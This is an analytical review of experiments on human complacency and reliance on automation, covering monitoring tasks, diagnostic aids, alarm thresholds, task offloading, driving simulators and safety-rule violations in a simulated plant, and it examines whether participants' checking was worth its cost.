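In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale to identify in advance people who might be more prone to complacency than others. It asks how much people agree with statements about everyday technology, such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." The statements fell into four groups, which the researchers labelled confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

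In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, Singh and the same two colleagues (1993) compared the scale with the behaviour of 24 non-pilots on the battery. Among people with high scores, higher scores went with lower detection rates, with a correlation of −0.42 (0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). This would explain about 18% of the differences in detection within that group. If half of the participants counted as high scorers, the correlation would have had to reach about −0.58 to be statistically significant. People who felt more alert and energetic at the start detected more failures under constant reliability, while introversion and extraversion made no difference. Singh called the relationship of complacency potential and energy with poor monitoring modest, but even that seems to overstate the result for complacency potential.

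The scale also performed poorly in a later study. Merritt and colleagues gave online respondents 12 of its 16 statements because they could not obtain the other four. The answers did not fall into the original four groups or fit a single overall trait. The total score was almost unrelated to how often people said they would monitor automated systems.

Their replacement measures two attitudes. Five statements are about using automation to reduce one's workload, and five are about whether monitoring it is worthwhile. One of the monitoring statements comes close to describing opportunity cost: "Carefully watching automation takes time away from more important or interesting things." The average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, so respondents leaned towards agreeing.

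Only the five monitoring statements predicted what respondents said they would do. People who thought monitoring was less worthwhile expected to do less of it, with a correlation of magnitude 0.38. But respondents gave both sets of answers minutes apart, and both were about much the same thing, so some correlation is unsurprising.

Findings on trust are also mixed. Griffiths and colleagues found that people who trusted the automation more than they usually did were slower to respond when they had to take over from it, especially if they were trusting to begin with. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports a replication attempt in which trust had no effect. With the more extensive form of automation, people who felt more engaged in the task responded faster. Employers therefore have little basis for predicting who will notice a failure, other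 than watching people work.

### What was a look at the gauges worth?

The battery closely resembles a busy supervisor's job, with continuous manual work and a machine that mostly runs on its own. But participants do not have to choose between supervising and earning money. Prinzel gave participants $25 or course credit regardless of how they performed. The 72 students in the 2026 study received course credit. The 1992 report describes the instructions and failure schedules in detail but mentions no payment for performance.

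Participants received flat pay, so no amount of monitoring earned them more than any other. They had only the instructions to go by, and these did not specify how much worse their tracking could get in order to catch one more failure.

The missing prices matter because catching a failure takes far more looks when the automation is more reliable. Suppose one look takes in all four gauges and always reveals a failure. Catching every failure then takes a look every ten seconds, or 60 in a ten-minute block. At 87.5% reliability, those 60 looks catch two failures, or one per 30 looks. At 56.25%, they catch seven, or one per eight to nine looks.

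If each look at the gauges cost one cent in lost tracking or fuel performance, catching a failure would have to be worth more than 30 cents to justify watching the better system, but only about 9 cents for the worse one. If catching a failure were worth 50 cents, both constant-reliability groups should have watched all the time, and a detection rate of 33% was far too low. At 5 cents, neither group should have looked at all, and both were checking too much. At 20 cents, only the group with the worse system should have watched, and it should have done so constantly. The similar detection rates would then mean that people with the better system checked too much and people with the worse one checked too little.

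## Comparing people's checks and alarm responses with a known optimum

The gauge-watching experiments did not show how many looks would have been enough. In two other designs, researchers can determine the best behavior beforehand. In a simulated control room, they know which readings a person needs to confirm a machine's diagnosis. In an alarm task with points for right and wrong responses, they can calculate which way of responding scores highest.

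### Verifying a machine's diagnosis

The control-room studies come from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin and use AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The simulated system keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests a response. The participant orders a repair from a menu, and the repair takes 60 seconds. Participants can test the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appears only after a mouse click and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer logs every check. They must also record one value every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

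Each fault has its own symptoms, so the researchers can list the readings that would confirm or refute a diagnosis. A participant's verification score is the share of those readings they open before ordering the repair, and complacency is how far that score falls below 100%. Moray and Inagaki had asked for this kind of standard. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, credit the method to a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

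*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) found a much higher share in a similar experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for ignoring instructions. Participants learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session, then practised with the diagnostic aid at the start of a second session. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth and last.

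On the first nine faults, participants opened 60% of the relevant readings on average. At the end, 74% of them followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who didn't. The verification score therefore gives some indication of who will catch a later failure, although people who checked more may also have understood the system better.

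About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. In the first of the two 2012 experiments, most had done so. Manzey and colleagues gave 42 engineering students one of three versions of the aid, while 14 others worked by hand. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the next one wrongly. Eighteen of the 42 students ordered the wrong repair for that fault, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Of the 14 people working by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly. People who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading once the numbers contradicted the diagnosis, but those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

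In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation just after each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Eleven people had accepted it. Six of them had skipped necessary readings, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway. The other four had opened all the necessary readings but could not recall them correctly, and three of these reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this pattern "looking but not seeing", and Duley's superimposed gauges had produced something similar. The numbers are tiny, but a perfect verification score doesn't rule out that a person failed to take in the readings.

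The score also depends on which readings are counted. In 2012 the researchers listed the readings that were useful for verifying a diagnosis and, separately, the smaller set that were strictly necessary. As the first experiment went on, participants opened fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. This change counts as growing complacency under the longer list but as learning to check efficiently under the shorter one. The 60% in the earlier study is a share of relevant readings, so it isn't directly comparable with the 93.5%.

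Even by the shorter list, people checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened.

### The effect of experiencing failures

In the study by Bahner and colleagues, half of the participants practised with an aid that overlooked two of ten faults. The other half practised with a perfect aid and received only the warning. When the aid first overlooked a fault in the test, 80% of the group that received only the warning failed to respond before conditions became extremely critical, compared with 18% of the group that had experienced failures. The latter group had also opened more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute instead of 14. But they verified diagnoses no more thoroughly and were about as likely to accept the wrong one.

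An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training verified later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable, so training meant to prepare them for every kind of failure has to include every kind.

Seeing the aid fail during the work itself had a similar effect. By the second fault that the aid overlooked in the test, the warned group was doing almost as well as the other group, with 22% failing to respond in time compared with 18%. In the 88-person experiment, half of the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. Only 2 of those 44 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. In the longer sessions, people who had seen an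 early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings afterward, compared with 92.0% for the rest, and they kept this up even as their stated trust in the aid recovered. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in a row before the final failure made no significant difference.

These results only partly support the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The conclusion holds if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some people still accepted wrong diagnoses after seeing the aid fail. Instructions alone also did little for the students in the 2008 study, all of whom had heard the warning. But experiencing a failure reduced errors considerably.

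The training may not have corrected a bias, though. Someone who has seen an aid fail once in six cases has good reason to think it fails often, and under the general checking rule a higher failure rate justifies more checks. If the aid at work fails once in ten thousand cases, this kind of training leads people to greatly overestimate its failure rate. The training may still be worthwhile where a missed failure could kill someone.

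### What verification was worth

A list of required readings shows which checks are needed to verify a diagnosis, but not whether verifying it is worth the effort. Participants received a flat €40 in the 2008 study and a flat €70 in each of the 2012 experiments, so checking did not affect their pay and only took time away from the repair and the two side tasks.

If a full verification takes 15 seconds, verifying all 19 diagnoses in the first 2012 experiment would take nearly five minutes. It would prevent one wrong repair, which wastes about a minute plus the time needed to find the real fault. A participant who wanted only to save time would therefore do better to accept every diagnosis.

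The experimenters had told participants to check every diagnosis, so "complacency" here means checking less than instructed. The design gives an unusually clear record of who skipped checks and when. Because each check is a separate, deliberate act, the task resembles a choice between supervising and working more closely than the multi-task battery does. However, participants could not earn anything by skipping a check.

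### A payoff table and its best threshold

Joachim Meyer, an engineering professor at Tel Aviv University, and his colleagues study a simpler situation, in which a warning light helps a person decide whether something is wrong. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A light showed how an automated system had classified the item, red for defective and green for intact. The participant then rejected or accepted the item and saw the points won or lost.

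| | Item is defective | Item is intact |
|---|---|---|
| Participant rejects it | Hit: +1 | False alarm: −1 |
| Participant accepts it | Miss: −2 | Correct acceptance: +1 |

Signal detection theory, which describes how to decide from ambiguous evidence, gives the best policy. (It calls a correct acceptance a "correct rejection", because the person rejects the idea that there is a defect.) For any length, one can ask how many times likelier it is among defective items than among intact ones. The participant should reject the item when this ratio is above a threshold β. If *p* is the share of items that are defective and *V* is the number of points for each outcome, the best threshold is

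β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(*V* of a correct acceptance − *V* of a false alarm) / (*V* of a hit − *V* of a miss)].

In this experiment 40% of items were defective, so without the light

β = (0.6 / 0.4) × (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

The participant should reject any item whose length is more typical of defective items than of intact ones. Intact items are more common, which is a reason to accept, but misses cost more than false alarms, and here the two cancel out.

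The light changes *p*, the chance that an item is defective. The better of the two systems was right about 87% of the time. Its red light raised the chance of a defect to 82% and lowered the best threshold to about 0.15. Its green light lowered the chance to 9% and raised the threshold to about 6.7, which means the participant should reject an item only if its length is nearly seven times as likely for a defective item as for a good one.

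The more closely a person follows the light, the further apart their cutoff lengths for red and green are. Someone who ignores the light uses the same cutoff for both, so the gap measures how much weight a person gives the light. Douer and Meyer made the lengths overlap more for half of the participants, who could classify only about 69% of items correctly on their own, compared with 87% for the others. Every participant worked with both a good and a poor system. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations of item length.

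| Participant's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Best gap | Actual average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 69% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 87% | 69% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 87% | 87% | 1.7 | 1.1 |

People adjusted in the right direction but usually not far enough. The shortfall was largest among those who most needed help and had a good alarm system. Over the 50 items that counted towards their assessment, they could expect about 13 points from judging lengths alone and about 35 from always following the light. Their actual ability to tell defective from intact items corresponds to about 31 points, which is less than they could have expected if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light.

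Relying too little on the light is the opposite of complacency. Douer and Meyer concluded that weaker participants overestimated their own ability. But participants' ratings show that they noticed which system was better, and the less accurate ones rated their own ability lower. They may have roughly understood the situation and still given the light too little weight.

### Reliance and compliance

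Meyer distinguishes reliance, which means doing nothing while an alarm is silent, from compliance, which means acting when it sounds. In current research on AI advice, "reliance" usually means accepting a system's suggestions, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers in that field have no agreed standard for how often people should accept them. Douer and Meyer had a payoff table and known error rates, so they could calculate the best response separately for red and for green.

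They did this in a second experiment with 30 students, all in the position of the weaker inspectors. One of the two systems turned red at the slightest sign of a defect, flagging 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones. A green light was therefore right 99% of the time and a red light only about half the time. The best policy was to accept almost anything with a green light and to judge mainly by length after a red one.

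Participants complied with red lights about as much as they should have, with an average cutoff close to the best one. But they relied far too little on green lights. After a green light, they should have rejected an item only if its length was at least about 100 times as likely for a defective item as for an intact one, but on average they rejected items once it was about twice as likely. At that threshold, a person rejects roughly one in seven of the intact items that the system has correctly passed.

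They had little chance to learn how accurate the green light was, because it came on for only about 20 of the 100 items. A light that was right 95% of the time could easily be right on all 20. But their cutoff would have suited a light that was right only about 73% of the time. A light that poor would almost never be right 20 times in a row, so inexperience can explain only part of the shortfall.

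The training results of Bahner and colleagues fit the same distinction. Participants who had experienced missing alarms relied less on the aid's silence but kept complying with its diagnoses. A single score for trust in automation would not show this difference.

### How closely thresholds follow the payoffs

Douer and Meyer never changed the points, so their experiments show how people respond to a light but not to payoffs. The evidence on payoffs comes from older studies. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) review them in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* and describe a recurring result called "sluggish beta", in which people shift their thresholds too little when the payoffs change or when defects become more or less common. Researchers have found this in psychology laboratories, factory inspection and the reading of dental X-rays.

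If a miss in the inspection task cost 10 points instead of 2, the best threshold without the light would fall from 1 to about 0.27. A participant should then reject any item with more than a 15% chance of being defective, instead of 40%. Someone with a sluggish beta becomes more cautious, but less than this optimum requires. If people adjust their checks in the same way, an employer who raises the penalty for missed failures will get less extra checking than the checking rule predicts. The alarm studies don't test this because looking carries no penalty in them.

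Similarly, the review found that people gave too little weight to good warnings and too much to worthless ones. Some kept responding to a light that was unrelated to the state of the system. The same habits can therefore make people seem to distrust a good machine and trust a bad one too readily.

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how much a person can add to an alarm. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for defective and intact items, in standard deviations, as the person or the alarm perceives them. If the person's sensitivity is *H* and the alarm's is *A*, the best they can achieve together is approximately

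√(*H*² + *A*² − 0.3*HA*).

Two partners who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach about 1.3 together. A person with a sensitivity of 1 working with an alarm that has a sensitivity of 2 raises the total only to about 2.1, even if they combine the evidence perfectly. A supervisor who is much worse than the machine at judging the same evidence may therefore add almost nothing. The formula doesn't cover machine failures that anyone who looked would notice, and supervisors are often there to catch those failures.

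The best response can be calculated exactly from the payoff table, but the points were worth very little money. Douer and Meyer paid each participant 40 shekels, about $12, and in each group of 15 they held a draw for a further 100 shekels, about $29, with better chances for higher scores. A participant who raised their score by 10% gained about 18 cents on average. Participants were penalized for mistakes but gave up nothing by supervising. They had nothing else to do, and each rectangle stayed in view for 30 seconds, so they had no check to skip and no other earnings to pursue.

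## Handing a task to a computer in order to earn a bonus elsewhere

In three experiments by Wahn and Schmitz, students in Bochum could track moving targets on a screen, or leave the tracking to a computer and solve puzzles. Solving puzzles earned them money in two of the experiments.

Each round began with 19 circles, six of them highlighted as targets. The student clicked on the targets they wanted to track, and the computer took the rest. All the circles then turned the same grey and drifted for 11 seconds. Afterward, the student and the computer each picked out their own targets. People can usually track at most four targets at once. Every student did 25 rounds alone, to find out how many targets they could track, and then 50 with the computer.

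A student who left all six targets to the computer could spend the round solving one puzzle on paper, which required finding a rotated copy of a figure among four candidates. Wahn and Schmitz chose these puzzles because they demand spatial attention, as tracking does, so nobody could do both properly at once.

### When handing over pays

In the two paid experiments, students received €15 plus 10 cents for each solved puzzle, up to €5 over the 50 rounds. But if the joint tracking accuracy of the student and computer fell below 90%, a student who had worked on the puzzles lost the whole bonus and €5 of the base pay. A student who never handed over the whole task kept the €15.

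Someone who always hands over and solves every puzzle therefore ends up with either €20 or €10. If *q* is the probability that joint accuracy reaches 90%, handing over raises average earnings when

20*q* + 10(1 − *q*) > 15,

which means *q* > 50%. A student who cares only about average pay needs to be just over 50% sure of the computer.

Puzzle errors raise that figure, because they shrink the bonus but not the deduction. For a student who hands over *n* rounds and solves a share *a* of the puzzles, the condition becomes

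*q* > 5 / (5 + 0.10 × *n* × *a*).

Students solved 84% of their puzzles in the first experiment and 89% in the second. At those rates, someone who hands over all 50 rounds needs to be about 54% sure in the first experiment and about 53% sure in the second.

Handing over only half the rounds is a poor hedge. It halves the possible bonus but still puts the full €5 at risk, so at 89% puzzle accuracy the student has to be 69% sure of meeting the 90% threshold. It also makes the threshold only slightly easier to meet. If the student tracks three targets in each of the other 25 rounds, the computer still handles three quarters of all the targets. If the student is 95% accurate, the computer has to be about 88% accurate instead of 90%.

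Students who knew nothing about the computer could do better by watching it for a few rounds before deciding, and some said they had. This is the only act in the experiment that counts as a check, and each round of watching means missing one puzzle, worth about 8 cents on average. Suppose a student thinks the computer is equally likely to be good enough or not, and five rounds of watching are enough to tell. Watching then costs about 42 cents in missed puzzles. Half of the time, the student goes on to earn about €3.80 on the remaining 45 puzzles, and otherwise they go back to tracking and keep their €15. The student gains €1.90 on average, whereas handing over blindly would lose 40 cents on average.

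### How often students handed over

In the first experiment, nobody told the 26 students how good the computer was, and they handed it the whole task in 51% of rounds. In the second, another 26 students learned beforehand that the computer was flawless, and they handed it the whole task in 82% of rounds. The difference is large (*d* = 0.91) and unlikely to be due to chance. A third group of 26 also knew that the computer was flawless but could neither earn nor lose money. They handed it the whole task in 57% of rounds.

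The second group would have earned the most by handing over every time. They kept at least part of the tracking in about nine of the 50 rounds, which cost each student around 80 cents. The first group's behaviour is harder to judge because the right choice depended on what each student believed about the computer. When asked after the 50 rounds, 16 of the 26 thought that it could track at least six targets. If those 16 had always handed over and the other ten never had, the overall rate of handing over would have been 62%, not far from the actual 51%. However, the students' beliefs may have been different before they had worked with the computer.

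The same laboratory had already run the tracking task without any puzzles. In *Offloading under cognitive load*, Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) paid 52 students a flat €10, and none of them handed the whole task to the computer. Half of the students knew that the computer was flawless. They tracked an average of 3.35 targets when alone and 2.19 when the computer could have done everything. Among those who did not know this, the average fell from 3.42 to 2.68.

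To compare the two studies, Wahn and Schmitz calculated what share of their usual load students handed to the computer. A student who tracks three targets when working alone but only one when working with the computer has handed over 67%. In the table, the percentages for the 2023 groups are approximate because they are calculated from published averages and differences.

| Study | Did students know the computer was flawless? | Puzzles | Rounds handed over completely | Share of tracking load handed over |
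|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahn and colleagues, first group | No | None | 0% | about 20% |
| Wahn and colleagues, second group | Yes | None | 0% | about 36% |
| Wahn and Schmitz, first experiment | No | Paid | 51% | 55% |
| Wahn and Schmitz, second experiment | Yes | Paid | 82% | 85% |
| Wahn and Schmitz, third experiment | Yes | Unpaid | 57% | 68% |

### Boredom or money?

Wahn and Schmitz concluded that having another task makes people more willing to hand over work to a computer, even if the other task pays nothing. In their view, students in the earlier study kept some targets because the alternative was to sit and wait. Among students who knew the computer was flawless, those with unpaid puzzles handed over 68% of the load, 32 percentage points more than those with no other task, a clearly significant difference. Those with paid puzzles handed over 85%, a further rise of 17 points that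 narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). When asked for their reasons, 11 of the 26 students with unpaid puzzles mentioned avoiding boredom and 10 mentioned trusting the computer. Many students with paid puzzles also mentioned boredom, although some said they wanted the money.

Pay may have mattered as much as the puzzles themselves seem to have, since the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about zero to about 35 points for its effect. The data can't establish that boredom mattered more than pay, because the two estimated effects differ by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

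The share of rounds handed over completely is arguably the better measure, since students could earn the bonus only in those rounds. Pay probably did affect this share, which differed by 25 percentage points between paid and unpaid puzzles. Wahn and Schmitz did not use this measure to test the effect of pay, but if students in the third experiment varied about as much as those in the first two, a gap of that size would be significant at around the 1% level. Nearly everyone in both groups believed the computer could do the job, so a difference in trust is unlikely to explain the gap.

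Removing the payment also removed the threat of a €5 deduction, and that threat should have discouraged participants from handing the task to the computer. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the bonus and the threat, and the bonus alone might have had a larger effect. The bonus was also small, at most €5 for a session of about 75 minutes.

The puzzles also make it hard to tell whether boredom was the reason students without one kept tracking. Those students may have continued because they had nothing else to do, or because they felt the experimenter was paying them to track. Wahn and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2023. A puzzle removes both reasons, since it gives students something to do and makes it acceptable to stop tracking. Some students may also have been curious about the puzzles.

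Finally, these comparisons are between separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned to them. Wahn and Schmitz report that the same experimenter ran all five at the same university within about 18 months, and that nobody took part twice. But participants earned €10 for about an hour in the earlier study and a base of €15 for about 75 minutes in the later one. Randomly assigning people to no puzzles, unpaid puzzles or paid puzzles would have avoided these problems, and larger groups would have narrowed the margins of error.

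### Delegating without watching

This design comes close to a choice between safety and pay, because students who kept tracking the targets gave up money to do so. But those students were doing the computer's job instead of supervising it, and students who handed over a round to work on the puzzle could no longer follow the targets. Since the computer also never failed, the experiments can't show complacency, however readily students handed over the task.

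Wahn and Schmitz suggest adding computer errors in a future study. Participants might watch the computer at first, see it fail, and stop handing it the task, or they might never look and so miss the errors, which would be automation bias. Measuring how much people watch the computer while they earn the bonus would also require a second task that lets them glance back at the first.

### Paid second tasks in driving simulators

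In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) put 30 drivers in a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself but could not get around a stopped vehicle. Drivers had to take over for two or three stopped vehicles in each session of about ten minutes. Meanwhile, they could earn a point each time they found a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. They lost 15 points if they came within 250 feet of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 if they hit it or the car had to brake at the last moment. The highest scorers won cash.

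Every driver completed one session without warnings, one in which a voice announced each stopped vehicle, and one in which the voice also told them whether to take over. They looked at the road 18% of the time in the session without warnings and about 12% of the time in each of the other two, which makes sense because the voice announced every obstacle.

The points allow a rough estimate of whether watching the road was worthwhile. Drivers completed about 145 searches per session, and at that pace, the time they spent watching the road without warnings would have been enough for about 30 more. Ignoring every blocked lane would have lost them at least 50 to 75 points, so some watching was clearly worthwhile. It is impossible to say whether 18% was too much or too little without knowing how many obstacles drivers would have caught with fewer looks. Petersen and colleagues measured how close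 drivers came to the stopped vehicles but did not report how many they reacted to too late.

When the voice gave full instructions, drivers changed lanes 85 metres from the stopped vehicle on average. The 15-point penalty began at 76 metres, which a car travelling at 70 miles an hour would reach about 0.3 seconds later. Petersen and colleagues wanted to help drivers get more done on the second task, and they treated late takeovers and fewer looks at the road as signs of trust. A researcher studying complacency might have described the same behaviour as a problem.

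This design comes closest to supervising for pay among those with a paid second task. Drivers could look up at any time, but they lost points for looking and more points for failing to take over. The main weakness is that only the top scorers received cash. A driver who is far behind in a contest has nothing to lose by ignoring the road, so the points lost per look don't correspond to a fixed amount of money.

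He (2020) instead promised a bonus that depended on each answer. Drivers in a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping could search lists of phrases on a touchscreen whenever they liked. The experimenters told them they would gain 20 cents for each right answer and lose 40 cents for each wrong one, with a total bonus of up to $8 that also depended on their driving. In fact, everyone received $50. The promise could still influence behaviour as long as people believed it, but drivers knew how much money they would lose for a wrong answer and didn't know how much they would lose for a driving mistake. He and Donmez (2019) found that, with automation, novice drivers used the touchscreen more than experienced ones. Experienced drivers also took shorter glances at it, and this difference was larger with automation than in manual driving.

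Other simulator studies pay for a second task but are further from the choice in question. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, the top three participants won 50 to 100 yuan for a score based 60% on how well they took over from the car and 40% on the game Tetris. The experimenters told participants to immerse themselves in the game until a warning sounded, which gave participants little reason to watch the road. *Driving and Multitasking* paid 10 cents a point for quiz answers, but participants drove the car themselves. Money may also have less influence in simulators than one would expect from the payment rules. When Harvey and Burnett (2019) introduced a financial penalty, people drove only slightly more slowly, and nobody drove very fast even without it.

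None of these driving studies has a pay-maximising benchmark, but *Dividing Attention Between Tasks* (Farmer, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) does, although its experiment involved no automation. Twenty students typed digits for points while a hidden cursor drifted at random. They could reveal the cursor and move it back to the centre, but couldn't type while doing so. If the cursor had left its target area since the last look, they lost half the points from that spell of typing, all of them, or a fixed 500, depending on the condition. The researchers calculated the best interval between looks for each student from their typing speed, accuracy and the time they took to reset the cursor.

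Students looked more often when the penalty was harsher, typing for 4.3 seconds at a time when they stood to lose half their points and 3.1 seconds when they stood to lose 500. Across the conditions, their typical interval between looks would earn about 94% of the maximum. They looked slightly too often in five of the six conditions. In the hardest condition, which had a fast-moving cursor and a 500-point penalty, they waited almost a second too long and scored 323 points on average, against 1,240 for the best pattern of regular looks.

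The most profitable strategy was instead to type for the full two minutes without looking at the cursor, because a student could lose the 500 points only once per spell of typing. At the average typing speed, this would have earned roughly 2,300 points. The students kept checking the cursor. They knew they would lose points if it wandered, but not how the penalty worked. Only the top scorer would receive a prize, a £10 voucher.

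## Breaking a safety rule to produce more in a simulated plant

The psychologist Annette Kluge and her colleagues in Duisburg-Essen and Bochum put an explicit price on safety, whereas participants in the driving studies couldn't know how much money they would lose by looking at the road. In most of Kluge's experiments, participants run a simulated wastewater plant and can earn 20 cents more each time they skip three safety steps. This design measures how much safety people give up for pay more openly than any other here, but the participants operate the plant themselves instead of watching an automated controller.

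### Two ways to start the plant

The participant separates a mixture of water and solvent by setting valves and tanks on a simulated control panel. The simulated year has 48 weeks, each lasting two or three minutes, and the participant has to restart the plant every week. The sooner the plant is running, the more it produces. In the version that von der Heyde (2015) describes in *Understanding the determinants of safety-related rule violations*, the first start-up procedure has eight steps and takes about 56 seconds.

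After 12 weeks, participants learn that this procedure has caused an explosion at another of the company's plants. The company bans it and requires a new one, which has three extra steps and takes about 73 seconds. Participants practise the new procedure and then run the plant for another 36 weeks, while the software records which procedure they use. Each use of the old one counts as a violation.

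In the basic pay scheme, participants believed they could earn up to €1.00 a week with the fast procedure and up to €0.80 with the safe one. The company audited the plant in some weeks, and anyone caught using the banned procedure lost that week's pay. If *a* is the chance of an audit, *F* the fine and *g* the extra pay from breaking the rule, the safe procedure pays better when

*a* × *F* > *g*.

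With a fine of €1.00 and a gain of €0.20, that means an audit chance above 20%. The formula has the same form as the checking rule, with the chance of an audit in place of the chance of a failure. An explosion would cost the participant nothing, so the audits are the only financial reason to be careful, much as planted errors are in Yin and colleagues' scheme.

The harm to others was fictional too. In the dissertation's first experiment, it made no significant difference whether a violation could injure nearby residents or only damage the plant. Participants may not have cared about the residents, or they may have kept in mind that the residents were not real.

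### Announcing the odds of an audit

In another experiment, von der Heyde varied what 148 engineering students were told about the audits. The company audited 1 in 20 plants each week in the second quarter, 5 in 20 in the third and 3 in 20 in the fourth. A third of the students were told these figures, a third were told only whether each quarter's number was small, medium or large, and the rest were told nothing about the odds.

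Students who knew the exact odds broke the rule most often, in 17.9 of the 36 weeks on average, compared with 11.9 for those with vague information and 10.3 for those with none. This was the opposite of what experiments on tax evasion had suggested. Von der Heyde's explanation is that people avoid uncertainty and that exact figures gave them a sense of control.

A simpler explanation is that the odds of an audit were too low to deter violations. Breaking the rule earned an average of 95 cents a week when the chance of an audit was 1 in 20, and 85 cents when it was 3 in 20, both more than the 80 cents for complying. Only at 5 in 20 did the average fall to 75 cents. Students who were given the exact odds could therefore see that breaking the rule earned more in two quarters out of three. A news ticker also gave this group the numbers of the plants under audit, so some of them may have worked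 out that their own plant was not being audited. Von der Heyde concludes from the result that companies should keep audit odds vague, but this advice may hold only for companies that audit too rarely to make violations unprofitable.

The 98 students who were told something about the odds broke the rule in an average of 5.7 of 12 weeks when audits were rarest, 5.2 when they were more common and 4.0 when they were most common. To maximise expected pay at the announced odds, they should have broken it every week in the first two cases and never in the third. Their behaviour shifted in the right direction but far too little, like that of people in alarm studies who barely shift their thresholds when the payoffs change. However, half of these students were told the odds only vaguely and could not have calculated the best response.

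A further experiment with 79 students kept the number of audits at four but placed them all in either the first or the second half of the 36 weeks. During the first half, students who faced audits broke the rule an average of 2.4 times, compared with 5.8 times for students who faced none. When the audits stopped, the first group's average rose to 5.3. When audits began for the second group, its average fell only to 4.9, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Over the whole period, the two groups did not differ significantly.

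Students in the second group could have earned €3.60 extra by breaking the rule in all 18 unaudited weeks, but on average they gave up about €2.44 of this. They had heard that audits would come at random, so fear of being caught may explain much of their restraint. Some probably also followed the rule because it was a rule.

In both experiments, students who were better at the safe procedure broke the rule less often. A less skilled operator loses more than 20 cents by complying, so the cost of safety may have varied from person to person.

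### Just after an audit

Tax researchers call a drop in compliance after an audit the "bomb crater effect". The name comes from soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. People might wrongly think another audit is unlikely so soon after the last, or they might break the rule to win back what the audit cost them. Learning from an audit can instead increase compliance, because people who are unsure how common audits are should raise their estimate after experiencing one, as Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009) note in *Sequences of audits tax compliance and taxpaying strategies*.

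In the simulated plant experiment with 148 students, rule-breaking fell after some audits and rose after others. The share of students who broke the rule fell from 51% in the week of the first audit to 40% the next week, but it rose by 10 to 20 percentage points after four of the later audits. Across all seven audits, 40% broke the rule in the week after an audit, compared with 36% in other weeks.

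That difference is statistically significant only by a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. All the students had their audits in the same weeks, so there was no unaudited group to compare them with.

Relaxing after an audit may have been reasonable. The seven audits fell in weeks 20, 25, 29, 34, 37, 43 and 46, never in two consecutive weeks, so students who broke the rule the week after an audit were never caught. An attentive student could have noticed this by the third or fourth audit. Von der Heyde recommends sometimes auditing two weeks in a row, which would remove the pattern.

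Even tax researchers disagree about whether the effect exists. In *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?*, Kasper and Alm (2022) ran a laboratory experiment to test three explanations for it, including winning back losses and misjudging the odds, but found no evidence of the effect itself.

### Showing pay as a gain or a loss

The plant's display can show the same €0.80 as "0.80" in green or as "−0.20" in red, the shortfall from the €1.00 maximum. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and take risks to avoid it. The red display should therefore lead to more violations.

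In two of von der Heyde's experiments, students with the loss display broke the rule more often than students with the gain display. The counts were 15.4 and 11.3 in the experiment on audit odds, and 12.2 and 6.2 in the experiment on audit timing. The earlier experiment about residents and damage showed no such effect.

However, the two displays differed in production target as well as in colour and sign. Students could reach the target on the gain display with the safe procedure, but reaching the one on the loss display required the banned procedure. Students with the loss display may have broken the rule because the company seemed to be asking them to.

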